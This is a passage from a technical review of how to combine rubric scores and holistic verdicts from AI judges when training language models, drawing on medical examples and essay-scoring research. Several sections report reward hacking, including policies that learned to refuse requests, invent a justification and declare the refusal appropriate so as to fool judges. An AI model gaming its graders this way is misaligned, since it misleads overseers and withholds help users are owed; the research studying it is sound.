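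Implicit aggregation may also lose the expert's priorities. In another experiment, Gunjal and colleagues removed the labels that mark criteria as essential, important or optional, and the HealthBench score rose from 37.2% to 38.8%. If the judge makes so little use of the labels, the weight of 5 on urgent care may have little effect either. The judge's prompt is also a poor fit for response C. The judge is supposed to rate how well the response satisfies the rubric, so C should get close to 10. A judge that marked C down for burying the urgent instruction would be right about the answer but would not be following its prompt.

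### Does grading by criterion match people better?

Huynh and colleagues expected judges that graded separate criteria to agree better with people, but found no consistent advantage. On one set of essays, tau between GPT-4o's scores and human scores was 0.44 for the overall score and 0.39 to 0.46 for individual criteria. On two other sets, tau was 0.70 and 0.63 for the overall score and lower for most individual criteria. For answers to written instructions, tau was 0.54 for the overall score, higher than for the share of requirements met, even when GPT-4o graded each requirement in a separate call.

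The researchers suggest two reasons. First, the overall guidelines for the first set of essays were complicated, which made a single judgment harder than on the other sets. Second, the share of requirements met counts every requirement equally, while a person giving an overall score does not. The wording of the rubric also mattered, since tau rose to between 0.47 and 0.55 when they added context and example essays to the criteria for the first set and graded each criterion separately.

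A rubric helped much more in *From Relevance to Utility* (2026), which compared a judge's choices between two sets of search results with human verdicts on 2,000 pairs. The judge agreed with people on 68.7% of pairs without a rubric and 79.3% with one. The people had considered how current and authoritative the results needed to be, while the judge without a rubric scored only their usefulness, so the rubric also specified what the judge should look for. Making all the weights equal lowered agreement by 0.3 points, while removing the criteria about faults lowered it by 6.5, which fits the view that omitting criteria does more damage than choosing weights badly.

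### Averaging the two scores or taking the lower one

If neither verdict is reliably better, averaging them seems a natural compromise. Let $\lambda$ be the weight of the holistic verdict:

$$\text{final score} = (1 - \lambda) \times \text{rubric total} + \lambda \times \text{holistic verdict}$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives the rubric total, and setting it to 1 gives a full override. Suppose for now that the model gives the fever responses the same verdicts as the expert. An equal average gives A 0.35 and leaves B and C tied at 0.7. B, the expert's favourite, comes first only if $\lambda$ is above 0.5, which means the holistic verdict has more weight than the rubric. The tie also hides the conflict, because B has a low rubric total and a high verdict, C has the reverse, and an answer with 0.7 on both would get the same score.

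The usual argument for averaging is that it reduces random error. If the errors in both scores have variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$, the error in their average has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2 (1 + \rho)}{2}.$$

If the rubric score and the overall verdict have the same error variance, averaging them halves that variance when their errors are uncorrelated, but removes only a tenth of it when the correlation is 0.8. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) makes the same point about errors on the criteria within a rubric.

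Two scores from the same model probably share some errors. In Huynh and colleagues' essay data, tau between GPT-4o's overall scores and its criterion scores was 0.75 to 0.82 when it graded all the criteria in one call. This was well above the human figures, but different people had given the overall and criterion scores. In the cleaner comparison on written instructions, tau was 0.64 for the model, with separate calls, and 0.53 for people. Close agreement does not prove that the errors are shared, but it does mean that the second score adds less information.

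Taking the lower of the two scores gives B 0.5, C 0.4 and A 0.2, which is the expert's order. Used as rewards, these scores give advantages of +1.07 for B, +0.27 for C and −1.34 for A. Under this rule, a response gains nothing by raising its higher score. B can improve by adding the advice on temperature and fluids, while C has to become shorter or move the urgent instruction up.

Taking the lower of the two scores has drawbacks. One mistakenly low score is enough to fail a good answer, as a wrong veto would. The two scales also have to be comparable. If a harsh judge rarely goes above 0.4, its verdict will decide nearly every case, which effectively makes the rule an override. The training experiments below all add or average the scores, so they provide no evidence on how the lower-of-two rule would perform.

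### A hybrid reward with a shrinking holistic share

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, average up to three scores. The rubric score $s_r$ is a weighted average in which each criterion earns 1, 0.5 or 0. The global score $s_g$ is a judge's overall mark out of ten, divided by ten, which it gives without seeing the rubric. The code score $s_c$ is the share of explicit constraints, such as a word limit or a required phrase, that the response satisfies according to small programs. If the prompt contains such constraints, the reward is

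$$R = \frac{s_r + s_c + \alpha s_g}{2 + \alpha},$$

and otherwise it is

$$R = \frac{s_r + \alpha s_g}{1 + \alpha}.$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets the influence of the global score. It is 1 when the system ranks existing answers, so every score counts equally. During training it falls steadily from 1 to 0 over 800 steps. Weng and colleagues reason that early responses differ a lot in general helpfulness, which a global score can detect, while later ones differ mainly in how well they meet specific requirements. They did not test other schedules.

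This schedule doesn't suit the fever example. The question contains no explicit constraints, so B and C both start at 0.7. By step 400, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and C leads B by 0.8 to 0.63. By step 800, the global score has no influence and C leads by 1.0 to 0.5. The global score therefore loses influence just when rubric hacking tends to begin, according to *Rubric Dropout*. A constant $\alpha$ isn't clearly safer, though, because the policy may also have learned to exploit the global score by then. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed rules do not explicitly resolve severe disagreement between the scores.

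They tested the components in two ways. First, they used RewardBench v2 to measure how well each scoring method ranks existing answers. Second, they trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, changing only the reward between runs. They evaluated the trained models on IFEval, which uses rules to check whether a model follows instructions, and WritingBench, which uses GPT-4.1 to judge its writing.

| Reward | RewardBench v2 | IFEval after training | WritingBench after training |
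|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Global score | 80.0 | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Rubric | 77.0 | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and global score | 84.7 | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, global score and code | 85.1 | 69.2 | 59.3 |
| Separate preference model | 84.1 | 56.1 | 58.7 |

For ranking, the rubric and the global score together clearly beat either one alone. This was also true of a weaker judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which reached 76.5 with both, although with this judge the rubric alone (72.2) did better than the global score alone (66.3). Some of this gain could come from a second reading, since the comparison doesn't include an average of two global scores.

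In training, adding the global score to the rubric raised IFEval by only 1.0 points and WritingBench by 0.5, close to the variation between repeated runs. The gains may be small partly because $\alpha$ falls during training. Averaged over the 800 steps, the global score makes up only about 31% of the reward weight on prompts without explicit constraints and 19% on the others. Used alone, the global score was also much worse than the rubric for writing, even though an overall impression might seem most useful there.

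The last row of the table shows the risk of choosing a reward by how well it ranks existing answers. The preference model, Skywork-Reward-V2, learned from comparisons between answers to give each answer a single score. It ranks nearly as well as the hybrid, but training on it left the policy slightly worse at following instructions than before.

Model verdicts were also noisy. Weng and colleagues took 100 prompts with explicit constraints, fixed 16 responses to each and scored them ten times. A response's advantage changed sign 18.6% of the time without the code checks and 11.8% of the time with them. When the sign changes, the reward would encourage an answer under one scoring and discourage it under another. Programs can't check whether medical advice is sound, however, so code checks wouldn't reduce this noise for the fever question.

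### Adding only what the rubric does not explain

Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, use the holistic verdict to fill gaps in the rubric. They trained Qwen3-4B on general chat prompts from RubricHub and sorted the criteria into five dimensions, such as factual reliability and communication style. As the rubric total rose, scores on the conciseness criteria steadily fell, and the average answer grew 38% longer between steps 400 and 600. The decline in conciseness did not show in the total because criteria about other qualities carried more weight.

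Their remedy takes the holistic verdict from the same Skywork preference model. Simply adding its score to the rubric total would reward the same qualities twice wherever the two overlap. They therefore use a technique called Cholesky whitening to remove the overlap. They first standardise the score on each rubric dimension, and the preference score, within the group of responses to one prompt. They then predict the preference score from the rubric dimensions by linear regression and keep only what the prediction misses:

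$$u = \frac{v - \hat{v}}{\tau}$$

Here $v$ is the standardised preference score, $\hat{v}$ is the prediction, and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of their difference. The rubric dimensions go through the same process one after another, so each keeps only what the earlier ones don't explain. The final reward weights all the resulting scores equally.

Suppose the rubric dimensions predict a preference score of +1.2 for response C, and the preference model gives it −0.3. The difference is −1.5, so C loses credit for something the rubric missed, as the expert would want.

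The researchers evaluated the trained models on Arena-Hard v2.0, where a judge model compares each answer with a reference model's. The score is a win rate, or how often the judge prefers the tested model's answer. The table gives the best checkpoint and the average over checkpoints from steps 400 to 600.

| Reward used in training | Best checkpoint | Average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 61.75 | 61.75 |
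| Rubric total | 70.79 | 67.41 |
| Preference model | 78.03 | 77.08 |
| Sum of the two | 79.00 | 78.12 |
| Equal weight for each dimension and the preference score, no whitening | 79.03 | 78.13 |
| The same with whitening | 81.20 | 79.58 |

The preference model alone beat the rubric by 9.67 points, and adding the rubric to it gained only about one more point. Whitening added another 1.5 points. Xia and colleagues don't report how much results varied between training runs, so the gain from whitening is promising but uncertain.

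A benchmark that asks a judge for its overall preference probably favours a reward that predicts overall preferences, just as HealthBench favours rubric rewards. In the experiment by Weng and colleagues, which used the same preference model, the better reward depended on the test. On WritingBench, which a model judges, training on the preference model gained 8.3 points and training on the rubric gained 7.5. On two tests without a model judge, the preference model did worse than the rubric, with −1.0 against +7.6 on IFEval and +4.5 against +5.5 on IFBench. The 9.67-point lead on Arena-Hard therefore probably overstates the difference in quality.

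Xia and colleagues also closed about half of the gap to the preference model without a holistic verdict. When they used only the rubric but standardised each dimension and weighted the dimensions equally, the late average rose from 67.41 to 72.46.

Whitening cannot distinguish a gap in the rubric from a bias in the preference model, because the rubric explains neither and both remain in $u$. Dividing by $\tau$ can also magnify the bias. If the rubric dimensions explain three quarters of the variance in the preference score, $\tau$ is 0.5, and the division doubles whatever is left. Xia and colleagues tested the method only on chat, because suitable preference models for medicine and science were not readily available.

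### Policies that learn to please the judge

Training against a holistic judge can show the effects of such biases. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the true standard. They trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9, then trained policies on the smaller judges' scores. Finally, they had gpt-oss-120b grade the policies' answers to check whether a rising reward meant better answers by its standard.

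With judges that gave a score without reasoning first, the training reward kept rising while the large model's scores began to fall. Giving these judges rubrics written by the large model did not solve the problem, which is evidence against implicit aggregation with a weak judge. A test before training would have given little warning, because the fine-tuned judges agreed with the large model to a similar degree whether or not they reasoned first.

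Policies trained with reasoning judges earned high scores from the large model too, but they did it by learning to refuse the request, make up a justification and declare the refusal appropriate. Liu and colleagues had already added a rule to the grading prompt against manipulative responses. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the default judge for Arena-Hard v2.0. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of comparisons on the creative-writing part of that benchmark. This is a reason to read the answers behind a high win rate, though it does not mean that Xia and colleagues' models did anything similar.

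Simpler exploits, such as length and politeness, can also raise a judge's scores. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a policy trained against a small judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, wrote long, repetitive and excessively polite replies, with needless questions and repeated confirmations of what the other person had said. Adding a reward based on length led to other exploits. The same tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was not used in training. A stronger judge may therefore help, but Liu and colleagues' policies misled a strong judge that had never rewarded them directly.

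One way to detect the problem is to check the judge against known answers throughout training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) defines reward hacking as a fall in the judge's accuracy during training, measured by the correlation between its verdicts and the correct ones. For medical advice, an expert would have to supply the correct verdicts and keep grading new answers as the policy changed, because a fixed set of old answers would not contain tricks the policy learned later.

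### A polished answer that says to wait

Suppose the policy writes a fourth response, D, to the fever question. It is warm, confident and well organised. It explains how to take the temperature, covers fluids and lists the warning signs, but advises the parent to wait until morning. Its rubric total is 0.5, the same as A's. The expert would rank D last, since A at least doesn't tell the parent to wait. The model judge gives D 0.95 because of the writing. The judge's verdicts on the other three responses still match the expert's.

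| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Override by the model's verdict | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.95 |
| Equal average | 0.35 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| Lower of the two | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Rubric total with a gate on urgent care | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Lower of the two with the same gate | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |

Under the override, D, the dangerous answer, has the highest advantage (+1.05, compared with +0.90 for B), so training encourages it most. The equal average also puts D first. Under that average, better style can make up for a missing urgent instruction, because the instruction adds 0.25 and so does a style improvement that raises the model's verdict by 0.5. Taking the lower of the two scores limits D to its rubric total, but still leaves it tied with B.

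The score of 0.95 also gives no indication of what went wrong. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains why, using a simple model of a judge that compares two responses. The judge's overall preference depends on

$$\Delta = \sum_{\ell} u_\ell \Delta_\ell,$$

where $\Delta_\ell$ is the difference in quality on criterion $\ell$ and $u_\ell$ is the weight that the judge implicitly gives it. Training receives only the overall preference. Suppose B is 0.8 better than D on urgency, D is 0.4 better on presentation, and the judge's weights are 0.3 and 0.7. The total is 0.24 − 0.28 = −0.04, so D wins. The judge would make the same choice if it had misread D's advice and believed that the two were equally good on urgency. The preference alone can't reveal whether the judge undervalued the instruction or thought that D contained it.

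A gate on urgent care gives D a zero however well D is written, and adding the lower-of-two rule also puts B ahead of C. But a judge that has just read all of D might be generous about "wait until morning" too, which is another reason to extract the advice on timing and check it separately.

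## When should a conflict go to an adjudicator?

Escalation sends a response to an adjudicator, perhaps a senior examiner or a stronger model, when the gap between its two scores exceeds a threshold. A standing rule settles smaller gaps. This reserves the expensive grader for large conflicts, whereas an override or an average treats every response alike, whatever the gap. With a threshold of 0.35, responses B (gap 0.4) and C (gap 0.6) go to the adjudicator, and the standing rule settles A (gap 0.3).

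Testing agencies have long used a third rater to settle disagreements between two raters of the same essay or interview. Their data suggest that a third opinion improves scores less than one might expect, and that how much it helps depends largely on which cases get one.

### Four ways to settle two essay scores

Suppose two raters give an essay 2 and 5 on a six-point scale. The table shows how four common methods resolve these scores, first with a third rating of 4 and then with one of 3.

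| Method | Final score is | Third score 4 | Third score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater mean | the average of the two original scores | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Parity | the average of all three scores | 3.67 | 3.33 |
| Tertium quid | the average of the third score and the original score closer to it | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Expert judgment | the third score alone | 4 | 3 |

If the pass mark is 4 and the third rater gives a 4, the essay passes under tertium quid and expert judgment and fails under the other two. Johnson et al. (2000), in *The relation between score resolution methods and interrater reliability*, compared four methods that testing agencies had reported in a national survey and warned that the choice of method may change how many papers pass a high-stakes test. Tertium quid also magnifies the third rater's uncertainty. In the example, a one-point difference in the third score moves the final score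 by two points, because it determines which original rater's score the method discards.

Raters can also talk until they agree. In *Rater Negotiation Scheme*, Sevgi-Sole and Ünaldı describe negotiation as a widely used method that researchers have largely ignored.

*Validity evidences for scoring procedures of a writing assessment task* (Elosua Oliden, 2022) compared rater mean, parity and tertium quid on a writing test from a professional setting. Tertium quid did better on measures of reliability, but its scores less clearly reflected a single underlying ability. The reliability result calls for some caution because discarding the outlying score makes the remaining scores agree, whether or not they are right.

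Szafran (2017), in *The Miscalculation of Interrater Reliability*, shows how large this effect can be. A university had pairs of faculty members score 113 student assignments on five dimensions of writing, from 0 to 4. When two raters differed by more than one point, a third scored that dimension, and the university normally averaged the two closest scores. It reported an average reliability of 0.67, calculated from the remaining scores, but the average for the original pairs was only 0.31. Szafran then put random numbers through the same procedure ten times and got a reliability of 0.64.

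A third rater may still have given some students a fairer score. But the reported reliability was hardly higher than chance would produce, so agreement after adjudication is almost useless for evaluating the graders. Likewise, anyone who uses a third model to settle conflicts between two judges should measure the judges' agreement before adjudication.

A second panel at the university, with the same rubric and similar training, had an average reliability of 0.75 before any adjudication. Szafran's best guess is that this happened because two of its members explained their practice scores forcefully, which led to a real discussion of the criteria. If so, a few hours of discussion improved reliability more than the third raters could.

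### How little a third reading can change

Hill (2001), in *Analyses of the Adjudication of Writing Essays*, had unusually good data for testing adjudication rules. More than 1,500 Pennsylvania students had each written four essays, and two separate teams of three raters had scored every essay on five domains. Hill could therefore apply a rule to each team's scores and check whether the results matched.

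Under the strictest rule, a paper got a third reading whenever the first two raters disagreed on any domain, which happened with 79% of papers. The correlation between the teams' totals stayed at 0.85, and the share of papers that one team passed and the other failed fell only from 14.0% to 13.3%. The share of papers on which the teams' totals were within two points rose from 56% to 68%. But the rule nearly always produced even totals, and rounding the original odd totals up to even ones raised that share to 64% without any extra reading.

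Hill then tried rules that concentrated on the pass mark, where a small change in score has the largest consequence. These are the results when the decision depended on three essays per student:

| Papers that get another reading | Share of papers reread | Students passed by one team and failed by the other |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 9% |
| One rater passes the paper, the other fails it | 18% | 9% |
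| The paper's total is just below the pass mark | 15% | 8% |
| Either rater's score is just below the pass mark | 28% | 9% |
| The student's total over three papers is just below the pass mark | 7% | 8% |

The differences in the last column are negligible. The teams disagreed on 146 of 1,719 students under the best rule and 150 under the worst. Rereading papers when the student's overall total was close to passing required the fewest readings, but it did little to reduce disagreement. Basing the decision on three essays instead of one helped far more, since the teams had disagreed about 12% to 18% of the time on a single essay, depending on the rule.

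Most of these rules also added up the two highest of the three scores, so a third reading could raise a paper's result but never lower it. For single papers just short of passing, this rule left 18% failing with both teams. Passing any paper that either rater had passed also left 18% failing and needed no third readings, though the teams contradicted each other a little more often (14% against 12%).

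### Errors that raise no alarm

A rule that calls in an adjudicator only when raters disagree misses any error that both raters make. Myford and Wolfe (2002), in *When raters disagree, then what*, examined the Test of Spoken English, which used a third rating to settle discrepancies. They analysed one scoring session with a program that compares each rating with the one expected from that rater for that candidate. The third-rating procedure dealt with obvious disagreements, but there were often other anomalous ratings that such a procedure can miss. Myford and Wolfe recommend adding this statistical check to the third-rating procedure so that an expert can review suspicious profiles before candidates get their results.

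*Accounting for nonsystematic error in performance ratings* concludes that adjudication matters most at the extremes of the scale, whether or not the raters agree. With two raters and a six-point scale, random error was most common in the middle, but averaging the two scores removed most of it there.

Another objection is that resolving conflicts only in a sample of responses can be unfair. American state testing programs often have a second rater score only 10% to 20% of responses, as a check on consistency. Palermo, in *The Quest for Consistency*, imagines two students whose answers are about equally good. Casey's answer happens to be in the sample, gets a 0 and a 1, and goes to a supervisor, who settles on 1. Leila's answer gets a 0 from its only rater and has no chance of being corrected. Palermo suggests that programs either score every response twice and resolve every conflict, or leave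 the conflicts in the sample unresolved and control quality in other ways. For instance, a program could regularly give raters answers that experts have already scored, and rescore the work of raters who do badly on them.

The objection applies to a training run in which an expensive judge gives a holistic verdict on only some responses. Two nearly identical answers to the same prompt could then receive 0.4 and 1.0, and training would discourage the policy from writing one and encourage it to write the other. The objection does not apply where every response gets both a rubric total and a holistic verdict.

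### Judges that pass on what they are unsure of

Developers of model judges can escalate more flexibly, because a model can estimate its own uncertainty before anyone asks for a second opinion. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) arrange several judges from cheapest to most expensive. The first judge compares two answers and picks one. If its confidence reaches a threshold, the verdict stands. Otherwise the next judge takes over, and if even the last judge falls short of the threshold, the system gives no verdict.

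Models tend to overestimate how often people will agree with them, so Jung and colleagues derive the judge's confidence from simulated annotators. They prompt the judge several times, each time with a few example preferences from a different human annotator, and average the resulting probabilities. If five simulated annotators give the first answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6, the judge's confidence in that answer is 0.7. With GPT-4 as the judge, this roughly halved the gap between stated confidence and actual agreement.

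The thresholds come from a calibration set of pairs that people have already judged, about 500 in the main experiments. The user chooses a tolerable rate of disagreement with people, α, and a tolerable risk that the calibration itself misleads, δ. Starting from a very high threshold and working down, the procedure counts how often the confident verdicts disagree with people. From this count it calculates an upper bound on the true disagreement rate, and it stops lowering the threshold before the bound exceeds α. With probability at least 1 − δ, the result satisfies

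$$P(\text{judge agrees with people} \mid \text{judge gives a verdict}) \geq 1 - \alpha.$$

Suppose α and δ are both 0.1, and 300 of the calibration pairs clear some threshold. If the judge is wrong on 20 of them, its error rate is 6.7% and the upper bound is about 9%, so the threshold is acceptable. If it is wrong on 25, its error rate is 8.3%, which is still below 10%, but the bound is nearly 11%, so the threshold fails. This extra caution is worthwhile. On a set of real chatbot conversations, with a target of 85% agreement, choosing the threshold for GPT-4 by the raw error rate met the target in only 54.4% of 1,000 random trials. The full method, with a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, met it in 91.0%.

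The method achieves its reliability by leaving some pairs undecided. In that experiment it gave a verdict on 63.2% of pairs, and GPT-4 made only 17.5% of those verdicts. Someone still has to decide the other 36.8% or do without those verdicts. The cascade cost about two thirds as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair when it used one simulated annotator per judge, but nearly three times as much when it used five.

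The open cases are hard for people too. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human judgments per pair. On average, 81.5% of people sided with the majority on pairs the system had left open, compared with 90.2% on the others. A single human adjudicator would therefore be less reliable on the cases sent to them than on the rest.

The guarantee covers the average of all verdicts, so a judge can meet it and still be nearly always wrong about one rare type of answer. It also assumes that new cases resemble the calibration set. The guarantee held when the answers came from different models than those in the calibration set, but none of those models had been trained to please the judges.

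### Sending unfamiliar pairs to a stronger judge

Later work used escalation during training. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) pairs a fast preference model with DeepSeek-R1, a much slower judge that reasons before it answers. The fast model, built from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and about 7,000 human preferences, estimates how much better one response to a prompt is than another. It also estimates how much the pair differs from its training data. If that difference exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 decides which response is better or calls a tie.

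A stronger judge may help when a model is unsure because the answers are unfamiliar, but it will not help much when the model is unsure because two answers are about equally good. It therefore matters which kind of uncertainty triggers escalation. Xu and colleagues escalate only when the answers are unfamiliar to the model.

To use these comparisons as rewards, they give each of the *K* responses in a group an advantage equal to its average estimated lead over the others:

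$$A_i = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{j \neq i} d_{ij}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the difference between responses *i* and *j*, as estimated by whichever grader handled that pair. A clear verdict from DeepSeek-R1 is treated as nearly certain, so a mistake in one will have a large effect.

On RewardBench, an earlier version of the ranking test that Weng and colleagues used, the fast model alone scored 87.3% and DeepSeek-R1 alone scored 92.3%. Sending the most unfamiliar 24.1% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised the fast model's score to 90.6%, in about half the time DeepSeek-R1 needed to judge every pair. Sending the same number of random pairs raised it to only 88.2%. The unfamiliar pairs took DeepSeek-R1 longer than the random ones, which suggests that they were harder, but sending just 9.2% of pairs by unfamiliarity was still faster and more accurate than sending 24.1% at random.

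On the harder RM-Bench, which tests whether style misleads graders, escalating 44.1% of pairs raised accuracy from 68.0% to 81.9%. Escalating randomly chosen pairs raised it to 77.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 alone reached 88.1%.

The benefits shrink once a policy trains on the resulting verdicts. On Arena-Hard, the untrained policy won 24.5% of comparisons. Training with the fast model alone raised this to 28.1%, and escalating 18.3% of pairs raised it to 29.8%, compared with 28.5% when a similar number of pairs were chosen at random. On MT-Bench, the best results with escalation and random selection were the same. Targeting clearly improves the verdicts, but how much it improves the trained policy is less clear.

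Xu and colleagues suggest that the most uncertain pairs could also go to people, whose judgments would then extend the fast model's training data.

### Dropping the responses on which judges disagree

A developer without a trustworthy adjudicator can keep the model from learning from contested responses. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called RaRE. Two judges read each response with its rubric and rate it as a whole, for instance from 1 to 5. Disagreement is the difference between their ratings divided by the largest possible difference, so ratings of 5 and 3 on that scale give 0.5. If disagreement exceeds a threshold, RaRE replaces the response's reward with the average reward of the uncontested responses in its group. This gives the response an advantage of zero, so training neither encourages nor discourages it.

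RaRE also gives more weight to more confident judges. It computes each judge's score as the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, and then weights that score by 1 / (1 + variance). Suppose one judge is certain of a 4, and the other is split evenly between 2 and 4. Their scores are 4 and 3 and their weights are 1 and 0.5, so the combined score is 3.67 instead of the unweighted average of 3.5.

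The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on Gunjal and colleagues' medical prompts and tested it on the English part of HealthBench. GPT-4o-mini graded the test answers. Because it had also been one of the training judges, the researchers later had GLM-5.3-Flash, a judge from another developer, regrade some of them.

| Judges used in training | Graded by GPT-4o-mini | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
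| None (untrained model) | 0.257 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 | 0.285 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 | 0.332 |
| GPT-4o-mini (best single judge) | 0.339 | 0.308 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 | – |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, average with dropping | 0.347 | 0.322 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 | – |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted, with dropping | 0.364 | 0.355 |

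Simply averaging Gemini and DeepSeek gave 0.307, well below DeepSeek alone. Dropping contested responses raised this to 0.347, slightly above the best single judge at 0.339. The best combination reached 0.364 and cost $4.46 in judge fees for the whole run, compared with $18.42 for training with GPT-4o, which scored 0.335.

The case for dropping itself is weaker than the first column suggests. Under the second evaluator, averaging with dropping scored lower (0.322) than DeepSeek alone (0.332). With DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini as judges, a plain average with dropping scored 0.295, lower than either judge alone. The experiment closest to letting one score stand unless a second grader objects used GPT-4o-mini for the reward and DeepSeek only to identify contested responses. The score rose only slightly, from 33.9% to 34.2%.

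The scores also change erratically with the threshold. On a smaller set of prompts, with Gemini and DeepSeek, the score was 0.314 with no responses dropped and 0.330 with a threshold of 0.30, which dropped about 5% of them. With a threshold of 0.35, which dropped 2%, the score was 0.273, worse than with none dropped. Either the score is very sensitive to the threshold, or it varies a lot between training runs. The published error margins for HealthBench come from resampling the test prompts, so they can't distinguish these explanations. In science, where the researchers repeated the training five times, the best combination scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, a difference they describe as not significant.

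They also read some of the contested responses. In one case, the rubric required a clear statement that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother, but the response concluded that overriding it could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated the response 4.99 out of 5, and a newer DeepSeek model rated it 1.96. Across four such runs, RaRE set aside about a quarter of 25,600 responses, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating in 99.61% of those set aside.

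Such a one-sided pattern means that the two judges mostly differ in strictness. In the bone-marrow case, the strict judge was right and its verdict should have been accepted. Dropping the response instead meant that it didn't get the low score it deserved. Liu, Harrington and colleagues warn that the filter may remove cases in which only one judge correctly notices a safety problem.

### From two graders to two kinds of verdict

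These studies cover disagreement between graders or a single grader's doubts. They don't test escalation when a rubric total conflicts with a holistic verdict, so applying them to that case is an inference. Essay raters normally share a scoring guide, and RaRE's two judges read the same rubric and give the same kind of rating. A large gap between two such graders usually means that at least one made a mistake or that they differ in strictness. But a rubric total and a holistic verdict can be far apart because the rubric omits something, even if both graders did their work perfectly.

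The adjudicator's instructions can determine which score tertium quid discards, even before the adjudicator reads the answer. Suppose the adjudicator for response C checks the four criteria again. The criteria are met, so the third score is 1.0, and tertium quid discards the expert's 0.4 as the outlier. If the adjudicator instead reads C without the rubric and agrees with the expert, the third score is 0.4, and tertium quid discards the rubric total.

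It would be better to show the adjudicator the criterion grades and the expert's reasons, and to ask why the scores differ. But graders drift towards a grade they have already seen, as Nagl's review found, so the adjudicator could record an independent verdict before looking at the other two scores.

The cases below the threshold need a rule too. The table shows the final scores of A, B and C if those cases keep their rubric totals and if they get the average of the rubric and expert scores. It assumes that the adjudicator agrees with the expert.

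| Threshold | Escalated | Others keep the rubric total | Others get the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | A, B, C | 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 |
| 0.35 | B, C | 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 | 0.35, 0.9, 0.4 |
| 0.45 | C | 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.35, 0.7, 0.4 |
| 0.65 | none | 0.5, 0.5, 1.0 | 0.35, 0.7, 0.7 |

At a threshold of 0.35, keeping A's rubric total puts A above C, as happened when the expert overrode only C. Averaging the unescalated response's scores prevents this in this example, and restores the expert's order even at a threshold of 0.45. Sending the whole group to the adjudicator whenever one response crosses the threshold is safer but requires more adjudication.

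The two scales also have to be comparable, as they do when the lower score decides. Subtracting the average difference between the two scores first can ensure that only unusual gaps count. In the fever example, the expert's verdicts average 0.17 lower than the rubric totals. After that correction, the gaps are 0.13 for A, 0.57 for B and 0.43 for C, so the same two responses go to the adjudicator.

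Even a rule that flagged 5% of responses would produce 16,000 cases in one pass through Gunjal and colleagues' medical data, and a rule that flagged a quarter, as in the RaRE runs just described, would produce 80,000. With this many cases, the adjudicator during training will usually be another model.

Suppose the developer drops contested responses instead of escalating them. Only A is uncontested, so B and C receive the same reward as A. Every advantage is then zero, and the policy learns nothing from the group. This is still better than using the rubric total alone, which strongly encourages C. But B gets no credit for putting the urgent instruction first, and A gets no penalty for leaving it out.

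### What a policy can learn from the flags

A policy trained with such a rule does not receive the flags as input, but they affect which of its answers earn rewards. The polished response D, which tells the parent to wait until morning, has a gap of 0.45 and goes to the adjudicator. An adjudicator who reads the advice can give D a low score, and training will discourage it. If D is dropped instead, the policy will produce such answers less often only if rewards for other answers make those more likely in their place.

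The greater danger comes from answers that both graders score highly. Suppose response E opens with the urgent instruction, covers the other three criteria in friendly prose, and adds a dangerously wrong dose of a fever medicine. The rubric has no criterion for doses, so E's total is 1.0. A model that misses the error gives it a holistic verdict of 0.9. A threshold low enough to flag this gap of 0.1 would also flag more cases than an adjudicator could manage.

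Suppose a group contains A, B, C and E, the reward is the average of the two scores, and a filter drops every answer with a gap above 0.35. Only A and E remain, with rewards of 0.35 and 0.95 and advantages of −1.41 and +1.41. Training then pushes the policy towards E, the answer with the dangerous dose, without using B, the expert's favourite.

If this continues, flags become rarer because the policy moves towards answers on which the graders agree. Those answers may satisfy the rubric and also read well, but the policy may equally have learned to make errors that neither grader notices. The number of flags doesn't show which has happened.

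In the RaRE experiments, two judges probably shared a preference for long answers. On a subset of HealthBench, the untrained model's answers averaged 1,610 characters. Training with GPT-4o-mini alone as the judge raised this to 3,869, and training with DeepSeek alone raised it to 4,260. If both judges do prefer long answers, comparing them won't reveal it. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, a length penalty kept the average to 1,815 characters without lowering the HealthBench score.

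Results were similar on 132 HealthBench conversations in which someone needed emergency care. Every trained model for which Liu, Harrington and colleagues give a breakdown, including both versions with dropping, did worse than the untrained one. The combination that did best overall lost 3.4 points on these conversations. The sample is small, but these are the conversations most like the fever question, and a second judge did not prevent the decline.

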